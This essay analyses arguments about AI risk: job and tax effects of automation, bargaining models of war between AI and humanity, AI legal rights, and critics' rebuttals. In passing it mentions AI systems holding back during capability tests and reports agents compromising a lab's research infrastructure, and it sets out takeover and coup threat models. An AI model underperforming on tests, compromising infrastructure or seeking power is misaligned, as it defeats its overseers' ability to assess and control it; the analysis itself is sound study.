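People who expect AI to be good for workers usually appeal to past automation, which left later generations with better jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. An AI system may be able to do both, as well as the new tasks that AI creates.

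This reply is a little too quick, because earlier machines also replaced people, as the power loom replaced handloom weavers. Workers as a whole eventually benefited because machines made other work more valuable and created new kinds of work, but the benefits came slowly. Irwin and colleagues point to the years from about 1790 to 1830, known as Engels' pause, when output per worker in Britain grew rapidly but real wages stagnated. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology makes most people better off only if it makes workers more productive and workers have the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

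If AI replaces people in new tasks as well as old ones, past automation is no longer a good reason to feel reassured, but it doesn't become evidence that AI will harm workers. Suppose someone who didn't know this history would put the chance of permanent mass unemployment from AI at 30%, and learning it lowers their estimate to 5%. If they then learn that the history doesn't apply to AI, they should return to 30%. They would need a further reason to think AI will harm workers before going any higher.

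Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which machines take over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise at first, because people become more valuable in the tasks that remain, and then collapse before the machines can do every task. If the model is right, rising wages in the early years of AI are not evidence that all will be well. But they aren't evidence for the model either, since wages would also rise at first if AI turned out like earlier machines.

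Economists have two main replies. The first is comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to give someone a job even if someone else would do it better. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or plan 20 repairs in an hour, and a person can write one report or plan one repair. In the time it takes to plan one repair, the system could write five reports, while the person could write only one. Together they produce the most if the person plans repairs and the system writes reports.

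Comparative advantage explains why the person would have work, but not what the work would pay. Nobody will pay the person more for a repair than it would cost to have the system plan it, which takes a twentieth of an hour of its time. The person can therefore earn up to £50 an hour if an hour of the system's time is worth £1,000, but only 10p if it is worth £2. Human wages would depend on computing power remaining scarce, as it is now. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power for that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but other research absorbed about 85% of the freed capacity.

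Comparative advantage did not save horses. They could still pull carts after engines became cheaper, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. People are in a better position than horses were because they own property and can vote for a minimum income.

The other reply is that people want other people to provide some services. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and audiences may keep paying to hear a human singer. As AI makes other goods cheaper, people may spend more of their income on these services, and human work could keep a large share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will compete here too, by offering patience and affection that people often can't get from one another, and they note that many users already describe AI systems as close friends.

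These replies are about jobs, and people can have jobs without having much power over their government. Irwin and colleagues give a formula, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable income from work responds to the tax. Suppose ε is 0.5. If 40% of income goes to capital, roughly as it does now, taxes on work can raise at most 46% of GDP. The maximum falls to 18% if capital's share rises to 80%, and to about 5% if it rises to 95%. In the last case, everyone might still have a job, but a general strike would threaten very little of the government's revenue.

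If demand for human work keeps labour's share of income high, the government will still need its taxpayers, and the argument for gradual disempowerment is much weaker. Comparative advantage alone weakens it much less, because people could have a comparative advantage in some work and still earn tiny wages. Neither point affects the argument about coups, since a ruler with an automated army could carry one out while teachers and singers kept their jobs.

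Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process. It would apply only to final consumers, so a government that relied on it for revenue would still need people with money to spend, even if it no longer needed them as workers.

The employment evidence so far can support either side. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, in which employment fell for early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI but not for experienced workers. Stable employment among experienced workers is what we would expect if AI were like earlier machines, but also in the early stages of Kulveit and colleagues' model. The decline among early-career workers fits another of Kulveit and colleagues' worries, that employers will stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, but slower hiring for other reasons could produce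 a similar pattern. Employment figures also cannot show whether governments have begun to need people less.

### How much does AI still need people?

AI systems now depend on people for nearly everything outside a computer, and for a good deal inside one. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, its agents had needed human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure leaves out failed tasks, so it may understate how much the agents needed help, but it may also be too high because researchers may have stepped in to save time when an agent would eventually have succeeded.

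Other figures in the same report suggest that the need is shrinking. Until June 2026, agents spent less total time working for OpenAI's researchers than the researchers worked themselves. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 working days for each human one. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning was still a very small part of the agents' output, and when OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, its staff could still shut down the service it used for training.

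AI's physical dependence on people is greater. People run the power stations, replace failed parts in data centres, and build the chips and the machines that make them. Davidson and colleagues say the dangers they describe require AI far more capable than today's, and that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Cheap robots would remove much of this dependence only if they could do the work.

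The argument about coups also depends on how many people AI needs and how quickly they could withdraw their help. An AI system that needs fifty thousand technicians doesn't need the country's other millions of people. A rentier state is similar, because only a few people produce its oil. A small group can still bring down a government, as the Iranian oil workers helped to do, but a ruler can also pay a small group well or keep it under guard. The workers at a power station could stop a data centre within hours, unless it had its own generators. A foreign chip maker could refuse to sell new chips, but a coup may be over in a day, and the old chips would keep working for years.

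## Do the differences between AI and human rivals make war more likely?

Human rivals often quarrel but seldom go to war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. This suggests that even if AI systems come to have goals that conflict with ours, both sides would usually do better to make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein doubts that this precedent should reassure us about AI. He lists ways in which an AI system would differ from a human enemy and uses a model of bargaining to work out how each difference affects the chance of war.

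He considers only AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can anticipate what others will do, and that are roughly as powerful as people. We could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would have almost no reason to negotiate with us. By "war" he means any large, violent and sustained conflict over some goal, so it could resemble a civil war and would not require an AI government.

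### Why rivals usually find a deal

Goldstein uses a model from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose A and B both want something they can divide, such as territory or computing power, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers peace if its share is more than p − a, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than p + b. Both therefore prefer peace when A's share is between those two figures.

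With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width is a + b, so a deal always exists as long as war costs something. Fearon therefore thinks that saying both sides hoped to gain from a war doesn't explain it. We also have to explain why they missed the deals that would have left both better off.

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states go to war. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein's argument works only if the differences between AI and human rivals make at least one of these problems worse.

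### Capabilities that are hard to measure

Suppose that A's real chance of winning is 0.6 and B knows it, but A may be mistaken. With costs of 0.1 each, B will let A have up to 0.7, and the outcome depends on what A believes:

| A's estimate of its chance | Least that A will accept | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes, anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | Yes, anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70 |
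| 0.85 | 0.75 | No |

Goldstein expects mistakes of this kind because AI is hard to assess. Nobody can work out a system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. Nobody has fought an AI system, biological weapons don't affect software, and the two sides might fight over networks and information instead of land. AI systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. Their reasoning is opaque because developers train them instead of writing their strategies by hand, so developers can't look up what a system would do.

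Two sides can be unsure who would win a war without disagreeing about the odds. If both put A's chance of winning at 0.6 and admit that they could be badly wrong, the same deals are available as if they were sure of that estimate, and rivals who dislike gambling will be more eager to take them. Fearon adds that two fully rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same estimate.

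Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives reasons to expect disagreement. An AI system may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may be overconfident, because many assume that AI will never be more than an obedient tool. Bluffing also works better when nobody can measure a rival's strength. Of these, only overconfidence clearly makes war more likely, but errors in random directions would too. An optimistic error can eliminate every deal that both sides would accept, whereas a pessimistic one only widens the range of deals already available.

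A war between human rivals shows how this can happen. In 1904, according to Fearon, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" means 90%, the two estimates add up to 140%, and a deal was possible only if the war would cost the two sides together more than 40% of what was at stake.

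Before the Russo-Japanese War, Japan's leaders knew much more about their relatively untested army than the Russians did. They could not convince the Russians that they were underestimating it, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. An AI system that had found a hole in a country's computer defences would be in the same position, since it could prove its strength only by revealing the hole.

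On the other hand, people can run a copy of an AI system through a mock war, which nobody could do with the Japanese army. Goldstein recommends such exercises, along with better tests and more research into how AI systems reason. These measures would make this difference much smaller, unless the systems held back during the tests.

### Shifts in power

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose an AI system and humanity have to divide one prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 in ten years. The AI would win a war today with probability 0.3 and a war in ten years with probability 0.8. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and whoever wins a war today also takes the later prize.

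If humanity fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. In ten years, fighting would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to humanity, so the AI could demand 0.9 and humanity would do no better by refusing. Even if the AI gave up everything today, humanity would end up with only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 in total, which is less than it can expect from fighting now.

| | Humanity's total | The AI's total |
|---|---|---|
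| They fight today | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, and the AI later takes all it can | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Peace, and the AI later takes only 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both sides would do better under the last row than in a war. But in ten years the AI will have no reason to accept 0.6 when it could get 0.9. Humanity knows this now, so it fights. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 0.5, humanity could get up to 1.4 from peace and would have no reason to attack. With these figures, an early war becomes worthwhile for humanity once the AI's later chance exceeds 0.6, double its present chance.

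Fearon points out that a declining side in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. He applies this to 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had a strong incentive to break the promise. He thinks this worry made Germany more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself.

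Goldstein expects large shifts of power in AI's favour. Systems have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, and AI may do more of the work of improving AI. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" has risen, which is some evidence of this. Goldstein also cites a 2022 study in which language models suddenly became able to do tasks that smaller models could not do at all.

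Some of those jumps may be less sudden than they look. A system that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. But winning a war may also require many steps to go right, so the chance of victory could jump in the same way.

The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon arguing that rivals can often bargain through a gradual shift. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) likewise attributes several kinds of bargaining failure to large, rapid shifts in power. A side that declines slowly loses little each year, and its rival can make up the loss with concessions along the way. AI's rapid improvement is therefore a difference that strengthens the case that war will break out.

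This difference less clearly strengthens the case for risk if the conclusion is that people will lose control of their future. In the example, fighting early leaves humanity better off than the peace on offer. The war might amount to little more than governments closing some data centres, much as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting the bomb. If humanity failed to notice the shift in power, it would stay at peace and end up with a tenth of what the two sides were dividing.

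Fearon also observes that a rising side can have a reason to limit its own strength, since doing so may save it from attack. Goldstein suggests that people cap the growth of AI's capabilities. In the example, a cap that held the AI's chance below 0.6 would make peace possible, and the AI would gain by agreeing to it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Some concessions shift power. An AI system that let people install an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and one that won the right to improve itself would be stronger. Goldstein thinks AI and humanity would argue about exactly these things. A similar problem arose in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and a war followed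 that both sides had wanted to avoid.

States can already break their promises to each other because no court stands above them, so an AI system that could do the same would be nothing new. But states share familiar limits that help stop a war from becoming total. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who called these limits focal points. A coastline, a border or the line between soldiers and civilians is obvious to both sides, and each can expect the other to stop there. An AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, so a war with one may lack these limits.

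Goldstein illustrates this with a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. Shared limits can raise that probability, and without them each side may expect the other to fight a total war. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a group of computers.

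Fearon doubts that a few states would have much trouble with a game like this, since they could talk to each other. Even if Goldstein is right, the missing limits mainly affect how bad a war would be. If both sides expect a total war, the costs a and b go up. Raising them from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first example widens the range of deals from 0.5–0.7 to 0.3–0.9. This difference could therefore make a war more destructive but less likely to start.

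Speed can narrow the range instead. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will refuse anything below 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, and B will not let A have more than 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so no peaceful split is safe from a surprise attack. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Goldstein treats speed mainly as a source of mistakes, but a large first-strike advantage from fast cyberattacks would be a more direct path to war. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages seldom eliminate every deal and more often make other problems worse.

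### Trade and legal rights

Other differences, or changes that people could make, make peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts from the fact that an AI system is legally its owner's property. The owner may delete or retrain it, and the system can't own anything or enforce a bargain. In the paper's model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

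A contract not to fight would not help, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that the law let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 it would gain by attacking.

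Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack should attack first. When trade is worth just over 5,000 in total, a side needs to be almost certain that the other will keep the peace before it is safe to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, peace is the better choice as long as there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other side will keep it. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would also help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

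Salib and Goldstein leave out that people value later gains less, and say that including this would generally just mean more exchanges, but more exchanges are not always enough. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which never reaches 5,000. With thousands of exchanges a year, that would be extreme impatience, but a small risk that trade will end has the same effect. If both sides knew when AI would stop needing anything from people, each would plan to attack just before that date, then earlier still to act before the other, and so on until trade never started. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace in their model requires a game with no known end, and they argue that human work could stay valuable to AI for a long time.

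There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These traders were people who would go on needing one another, which may not be true of humans and AI.

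Legal rights could also backfire, because an AI system that can earn money can buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict with AI of roughly human power is practically assured without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They concede that a delayed war could be more damaging if the AI had become too strong to beat by then. They would make the rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm people.

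Their reply depends heavily on the claim that war is almost certain without AI rights. That claim follows from a model in which the two sides can only attack or ignore each other, whereas Fearon's rivals can divide what they are fighting over. If the chance of war without rights were 20%, rights that made AI stronger could raise it. The case for rights is therefore stronger if the law can also slow the shift in power.

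### Programs that can bind themselves

Unlike a human leader, an AI system might eventually be able to open up its mind, or do something close to that, to prove that it will keep a promise. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how two AI agents could commit to programs that determine how they will bargain, and let each other verify those commitments. A program can respond to the other side's program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

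DiGiovanni writes about bargaining between AIs, but the idea also applies to shifts in power. In the example with two prizes, war broke out because the AI could not credibly promise to take only 0.6 later. If people could inspect the system and confirm that it would keep to 0.6, both sides would prefer peace. No government could give an AI the same kind of proof, but in that example the only obstacle to peace is the lack of a credible promise from the AI.

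The opacity of AI systems currently makes such commitments hard to verify. DiGiovanni lists tools that AIs might develop and that might make verification possible, including better methods for interpreting what goes on inside a system. Copying is another obstacle, because a promise built into one copy does not bind an altered copy or a successor trained without it.

Binding commitments can also cause wars. If one agent locks in a demand for 50% and the other a demand for 70%, neither can back down, and they end up in conflict over a dispute that two hesitant people might have settled. So although verifiable promises of restraint favour peace, the ability to make such binding commitments favours war when both sides use it to threaten.

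### One AI and one humanity

All of these models have two players, but there are many governments and companies, and there may be many AI systems with different goals. Fearon assumes that each state acts as one, though he acknowledges that domestic politics may matter a great deal. Salib and Goldstein defend the simplification for AI, arguing that copies of one system that share a goal and can coordinate are in effect a single decision-maker, and that the first such system might discourage investment in others. Goldstein adds that his analysis applies equally to one powerful agent, a swarm of copies or an organisation of different AIs.

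The simplification is harder to defend on the human side. Salib and Goldstein themselves note that a company gains from shutting down a disobedient system, while the danger of retaliation falls on everyone. In Fearon's model, if someone decides for A but bears almost none of A's war costs, the smallest share they will accept rises from 0.5 to almost 0.6, which cuts the range of possible deals nearly in half.

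If the AIs are divided too, they may be less able to fight together, which is why Goldstein recommends building systems that think in very different ways. But people would need a separate deal with each group. If there were ten groups and each deal had an independent 5% chance of breaking down, the chance of at least one breaking down would be about 40%. A war with one group would probably be smaller than a war with all ten, though.

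AI systems might also take the side of the country that built them. The most likely war would then be between human states, with AI on both sides, and several of the differences Goldstein describes would still matter. A government that could not measure a rival's AI might underestimate it, and a government that expected the rival's AI to improve suddenly would have a reason to attack before that happened.

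## Why are strengthening differences offered as rebuttals?

People who reject a conclusion about risk sometimes cite a difference as reassuring even though it makes that conclusion more likely. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, and a few prominent examples can't show whether it is common. Some critics who appear to make this mistake are right about the claim they meant to attack.

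### No drive to dominate

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the argument that because advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, a very intelligent AI would do the same to us. He answers that there is no law that intelligent agents "must turn into ruthless conquistadors". He argues that human intelligence comes with a wish to dominate rivals because natural selection is a competition, but engineers need not include that wish when they design an AI system.

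The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same case a year later in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. They also argued that intelligence and dominance don't always go together, even among animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates.

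All three cite a weakening difference, and they are right to. The chance that an AI system takes over is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If those chances are 20% and 30%, the chance of takeover is 6%. If the missing drive cuts the chance of trying to 2%, the chance of takeover falls to 0.6%, however well Cortés did with 500 men.

It is less clear how much the missing drive lowers that figure. An AI system might seek control without valuing it for its own sake, because control helps with almost any other goal. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out this argument and then doubts part of it. She imagines a thermostat that builds a mining empire to pay for keeping a room at 68 degrees. An ordinary thermostat also works towards a set temperature but uses almost none of the possible ways to reach it. Useful AI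 systems could fall anywhere between the two, and she thinks buyers may prefer predictable ones.

AI might also acquire drives that it did not inherit. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that evolution shows that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. The article questions whether a machine can want anything. If it can't, Harari's precedent is much weaker, but a system may still do harm without wanting to. Pinker wrote that no program had made a move towards taking over its laboratory, which was fair in 2018. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, though the incident doesn't show that they wanted power.

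Whether this difference weakens or strengthens the case for risk depends on which risk is being argued. Zador and LeCun accept that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war, but they expect the robots to stay under human command, so that "we will have only ourselves to blame". If the worry is a coup, that obedience adds to the risk, because the robots will not refuse a plotter's orders.

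### A brain in a vat

Pinker also argues that an AI system that wanted power could not take it without people's cooperation, and would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a faster chip for itself in an instant but then needs a factory to make it, with energy, specialised equipment and materials from all over the world.

Naam's point weakens the conclusion that AI could take over almost as soon as someone switched it on. But the conquistadors needed cooperation too. Cortés would probably have died in Mexico in 1519 if the Tlaxcalans had not offered him an alliance, so his conquest shows what someone can do while depending on others. Pinker repeats the argument in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he says an AI could not build what it needs unless its "human victims worked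 to give it control". The Tlaxcalans did something close to that without expecting to become victims. The Spaniards did have bodies, which AI lacks, and this difference weakens the case for a physical conquest.

### Plutonium and graphics chips

Technology venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also relies on AI's lack of a survival drive. According to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". He says that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that billions of years of evolution have not primed it to fight for survival.

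Andreessen handles misuse differently. Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of his views, lists the use of AI by bad people as the "one real risk", and then objects that nobody can contain mathematics and code as governments contain plutonium. Andreessen concedes the danger but objects to a policy of containment, which he thinks would require totalitarian oppression. The difference does count against that policy, even though it also seems to strengthen the case for risk, since a dangerous thing is worse if nobody can contain it.

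It is still odd that Andreessen uses both arguments in one case for optimism. He can consistently hold that each user controls an AI system and that no government can control all the users, but if both claims are true, anybody who wants to do harm with AI can get a system that obeys. He uses the first argument to answer the fear that machines will rebel, but combined with the second, it gives people more reason to fear criminals.

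Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, comes closest to the plain mistake. According to the technology news site dev.ua, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with supplying nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei argued that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing chips, and that Americans have no reason to give its AI industry a "giant boost". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* gives Huang's reply. "There are a billion people with Nvidia GPUs," he said, referring to the graphics chips that run both video games and AI. He added that he recommends them to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

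Huang has named two differences between graphics chips and bombs, which are that chips have harmless everyday uses and that a billion people own them. The first is a good reason to reject the idea that every sale arms somebody. The second does not show that the chips are safe, since nobody would be reassured if a billion people had bombs. If the concern is that governments could lose control of dangerous AI, hardware in a billion hands would make that more likely, though most of those chips are far too weak to run the largest models.

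Neither difference affects Amodei's conclusion much. A type of chip can be a good present for a nephew and still help a rival country catch up if the country gets the most advanced versions in large numbers. Huang sells the chips and Amodei competes with Chinese developers, so each also has a commercial reason for his view.

| Difference cited | Conclusion it weakens | Conclusion it strengthens |
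|---|---|---|
| AI did not evolve a drive to dominate (Pinker, Zador and LeCun, Andreessen) | An AI system will try to seize power for itself | A ruler with AI soldiers could seize power, since they won't refuse |
| AI depends on people and factories (Pinker, quoting Naam) | AI could take over almost at once | None |
| Nobody can contain code like plutonium (Andreessen) | Governments should control AI as they control plutonium | Criminals could get hold of dangerous systems |
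| A billion people own Nvidia chips (Huang) | Governments could stop AI by rationing all such chips | Dangerous AI could spread beyond anyone's control |

Grace shows how a critic can avoid the problem. She disputes the common argument that humans overpowered other species because they are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent would therefore overpower humans. She thinks human power comes mostly from knowledge that people share and accumulate, and from their ability to coordinate. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean.

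Many critics would have stopped there, but Grace asks what her correction implies for AI. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating, so they may be in an even stronger position than the usual argument suggests. She also looks for reasons their position might be weaker. Society may not let AI systems own things or hold office, and their earnings may go to their owners. About a hundred thousand people worked on the Manhattan Project for several years, so a single system somewhat cleverer than a person is unlikely to match them.

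### Three ways to arrive at the same remark

A critic may be attacking the comparison itself. Someone who says only that AI is like the atomic bomb has not stated a conclusion, so the critic can attack only the comparison, and any striking difference will do. Huang seems to be doing this when he calls the analogy "stupid" and complains that people who start from it can't finish a thought. Pointing out a difference is a fair reply to someone who offers the comparison as the whole argument, but it becomes a mistake if the critic then infers that AI is safe.

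Or the critic may have a different conclusion in mind, as Andreessen does. He and an advocate of AI regulation could agree that code is harder to contain than plutonium, and each could correctly think that this supports their side.

The critic may also assume that an analogy is only as strong as the resemblance between the cases. Under Hume's rule that every departure from similarity reduces the evidence, AI's copyability counts against the nuclear comparison simply because warheads lack it. Of the three habits, only this one is an error of reasoning in itself.

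One way to tell these critics apart is to reply that the difference makes the danger worse and see what they say next. A critic who was attacking the likeness will probably say we should drop the comparison. One who had another conclusion in mind will likely restate it, and one who measures resemblance will tend to list more differences.

### Poodles, Dobermans and German shepherds

Psychologists have studied whether people judge arguments by resemblance, using examples about animals and plants rather than AI. In *Similarity, plausibility, and judgments of probability*, Smith, Shafir and Osherson (1993) examined arguments that carry a property over from one category to another, such as "Dobermans have sesamoid bones, therefore German shepherds have sesamoid bones." People judged how probable the conclusion was, assuming the premise was true.

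Few people know anything about sesamoid bones, and with unfamiliar properties like this one, people judged the arguments by similarity. Dobermans resemble German shepherds, so the argument seemed strong. With a familiar property, such as being able to bite through wire, people also considered how plausible the premise and conclusion were. They reliably preferred the argument "poodles can bite through wire, therefore German shepherds can" to the same argument from Dobermans, although Dobermans are much more similar to German shepherds than poodles are.

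A calculation shows why the preference makes sense. Suppose the wire is equally likely to be thin or thick. Any dog can bite through thin wire. Poodles can't bite through thick wire, while Dobermans and German shepherds each have a 50% chance of doing so.

- If poodles can do it, the wire must be thin, so German shepherds certainly can.
- If Dobermans can do it, the chance that the wire is thin rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance for German shepherds is then 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6, or about 83%.

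The weaker dog's success is better evidence because we learn more about the wire from it. An a fortiori argument from an alarming precedent works the same way. When a badly placed attacker succeeds, we learn that the task was easier than we thought.

Smith and colleagues' explanation also gives people who use such arguments a reason for caution. They proposed that a surprising premise makes people revise their beliefs to fit it. Someone who hears that poodles can bite through the wire may decide that the wire is weak, or that poodles are stronger than they look. Only the first revision tells us much about German shepherds. Similarly, someone surprised by the fall of Tenochtitlan may conclude that empires are fragile, or that Cortés had more help than the popular story suggests. Hassig's estimate of 60,000 or more allied warriors favours the second conclusion, which gives less support to the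 argument about AI.

Their mathematical model of these revisions has a flaw. It assigns numbers to a dog's strength and to the strength the task requires. If poodles have a strength of 5 and the wire requires 7, the model gives them a one-in-three chance. Doubling both numbers amounts to changing the units, yet the chance falls to one in five. But the finding about poodles does not depend on the model.

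Later research put more weight on causes. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, Medin, Coley and colleagues describe a tree expert who was asked which of two diseases was more likely to affect all trees, one that infects river birches or one that infects white oaks. He chose the birch disease, because birches catch everything and "if one gets it they all get it". He then chose the disease of the gingko, a tree that resists nearly everything, because "it must be a very powerful disease". He felt he had contradicted himself, but Medin and colleagues point out that he had not. His reasoning about the gingko was an a fortiori argument.

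Medin and colleagues then asked 30 students in the United States, 138 in Australia and 36 in Belgium to rate arguments from 1 (weak) to 9 (strong) and to explain their ratings. The properties had meaningless labels such as "Property X12", which should have led the students to judge by similarity. But some of the pairs had an obvious causal link. For example, cows don't resemble grass, but they eat it, so a substance in grass might end up in cows. Medin and colleagues also expected "gazelles have it, therefore lions have it" to seem stronger than the reverse, although the animals are equally similar in either order. They report that causal links and shared properties both affected the ratings.

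Causal stories can also make an argument look stronger than it is. Medin and colleagues predicted that people might find it more convincing that a property of grain carries over to mice and hawks than that it carries over to hawks alone. This would be a mistake, because two claims together are never more probable than either one alone. The mice only make it easier to imagine how the property gets from grain to hawks. Someone who fills in each step between Cortés and an AI takeover may similarly persuade an audience, even though each added step is one more that might not happen.

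Their theory suggests another reason people talk past each other about AI. Listeners assume that a speaker chose a premise because it is relevant, and they look for the feature that makes it relevant. If someone says that skunks have Property X and therefore zebras do too, people think of stripes, but if the conclusion is about onions, they think of smell. "AI is like nuclear weapons" has no conclusion to guide listeners, so they will probably think of the most distinctive thing about nuclear weapons, which is that they destroy cities. Huang's remark about his family makes sense as an answer to that, but Amodei's argument was about not giving a rival an advantage.

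These experiments suggest that people judge an argument by resemblance mainly when they don't know how the property works. According to Medin and colleagues, experts on trees and birds, and the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who know their local animals well, often reason from causes and ecology where American undergraduates rely on similarity. Few people know how an AI takeover would work, so most may judge arguments about it by resemblance, as with sesamoid bones rather than biting through wire. The third habit is therefore a plausible explanation of what a general audience finds persuasive. It fits Pinker, Zador and LeCun less well, since they give a cause for human dominance and argue that AI lacks it. But none of the participants were judging arguments about AI, so applying these results to AI is itself an argument from analogy.

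### Barnett's objection to the precedents themselves

Matthew Barnett, who attributed the conquests largely to disease, has a more general objection that would make most of this discussion irrelevant. He complains that speakers choose analogies selectively, and argues that such analogies show at most that something is possible. He doesn't mind analogies that explain a new idea or convey how somebody feels. But he considers them weak as arguments unless someone has gathered all the relevant past cases, including those that don't support the argument, and worked out how often the outcome occurred.

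Barnett's example is the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people don't try to maximise their descendants, so a trained AI system might also end up with goals its developers did not intend. Barnett accepts that this could happen, but asks why someone estimating how likely it is should compare training with evolution rather than with how a person learns during one lifetime.

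An alarming precedent is weak evidence if an advocate went looking for one. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. Because history is full of disasters, the advocate will find an alarming precedent 95% of the time if AI is dangerous and 90% of the time if it isn't. Hearing the precedent should raise the listener's estimate to only about 10.5%. The Institute for Law & AI's list of 55 analogies suggests that such precedents are easy to find.

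If Barnett is right, the reply "that difference makes it worse" does not answer the objection. An a fortiori argument shows that the chance of disaster is at least as high for AI as it was in the precedent. If a carefully picked precedent shows only that the chance was above zero, the argument shows only that it is above zero for AI too, even if every difference strengthens the conclusion. The reply may still make a good point about the feature itself. For example, a thief gains something from being able to copy an AI model, regardless of any comparison with plutonium. But that is an argument about AI, which is what Barnett wants people to give.

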